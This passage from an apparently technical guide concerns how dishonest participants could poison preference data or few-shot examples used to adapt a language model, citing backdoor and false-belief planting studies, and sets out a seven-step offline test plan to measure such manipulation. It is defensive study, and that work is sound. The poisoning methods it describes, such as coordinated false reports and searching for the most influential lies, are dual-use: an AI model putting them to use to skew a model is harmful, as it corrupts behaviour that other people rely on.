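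A designer can therefore learn from published poisoning counts how far a given number of reports can move a model, but not whether anyone would want to submit those reports. The counts may also make a scheme look more fragile than it is, since participants who care about ordinary questions can't rely on a rare trigger.

In other ways, participants have an easier task than attackers. They don't need to hide a trigger, and they often want the model to do more or less of something it already does. Many may also exaggerate in the same direction without coordinating, because they share a preference.

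### What is known about planted context examples

The number of poisoned examples needed to attack a model during training is of little use for assessing few-shot adaptation, where a group may supply only 15 context examples. A single planted example is then almost 7% of the context, and an attack that needs 250 examples is impossible.

Planted examples can influence a model without training it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes earlier attacks that changed how a model reasoned by placing backdoors in the worked examples in its prompt. These attacks concern reasoning and code, not group preferences. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) altered the examples that a model used to label the sentiment of health-related tweets. In its sample results, the model was 33% accurate with the original examples and 37% accurate with the altered ones. Guessing among three labels would also be right about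 a third of the time, so these figures are weak evidence about the attack.

Sun and colleagues tested their in-context adapter on preferences that differed from those in its training data, but the people in those tests weren't lying. The label-swapping experiment by Wang, Zhao and colleagues is the closest published test, but it didn't measure who would gain from a lie. A designer who uses a few-shot adapter therefore has to design and run a test of who gains.

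### A test plan

The designer should run the test offline, on a copy of the system that no one else uses. The simulated participants need known preferences, which the designer can base on real reports from people with confirmed identities. Otherwise there is no way to tell whether a lie helped the liar. Three kinds of planted reports cover most of the risks:

| Planted reports | What the simulated participants do | Where to look for effects |
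|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | Overstate their true views, each on their own | Related questions that the survey left out |
| Coordinated | Submit the same false answers to reach a shared goal | Subjects with few honest reports, and prompts with the group's label |
| Off-topic | Misreport on one subject to change the model on another | The subject they care about, and the one they lied about |

The test then has seven steps:

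1. Train the model several times on honest reports alone to measure the noise.
2. Fix the pass mark before planting anything. For example, ten dishonest participants must not move any important behaviour by more than five percentage points, and none of them may gain more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of participants should reflect how many people could plausibly coordinate or how many accounts one person could create.
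3. Plant reports in rising numbers, such as the output of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 participants. Small steps matter because a model can change abruptly. *Layer of Truth* (2025) found that models adopted false beliefs in sudden jumps as training on planted text continued, and that some beliefs changed more easily than others.
4. Hold the number of planted reports fixed and vary the number of honest ones, both on the same subject and on unrelated subjects. This shows whether the count or the share matters, and whether honest reports strengthen the planted ones.
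5. Measure the results on questions that nobody asked in the survey. The model should answer in its own words as well as choose between options, since the two gave very different results in the user-rating study.
6. Calculate each simulated liar's utility from the whole model and compare it with what honest reports would have given them. Record the losses of honest participants as well.
7. Search for worse lies than the ones in the table. With DPO, the length of β · v can identify the comparisons where a false answer would have most influence.

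The pass mark has to be a difference large enough to detect. If a behaviour appears in about half of the answers to 1,000 test questions, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A pass mark of five points is then just large enough, while a pass mark of one point would require far more questions.

Testing three kinds of reports at six numbers of participants, with three repetitions each, takes 54 training runs. That is affordable for a small adapter but not for a large model, so the designer can run most of the tests on a smaller model and repeat only the most damaging ones at full size. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed almost the same number of poisoned samples across models of very different sizes, which gives this shortcut some support, although they tested only simple backdoors.

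If the scheme fails, the designer should change it and test it again with new questions. Adjusting the scheme until it passes on the old questions could leave the same weakness on all the others.
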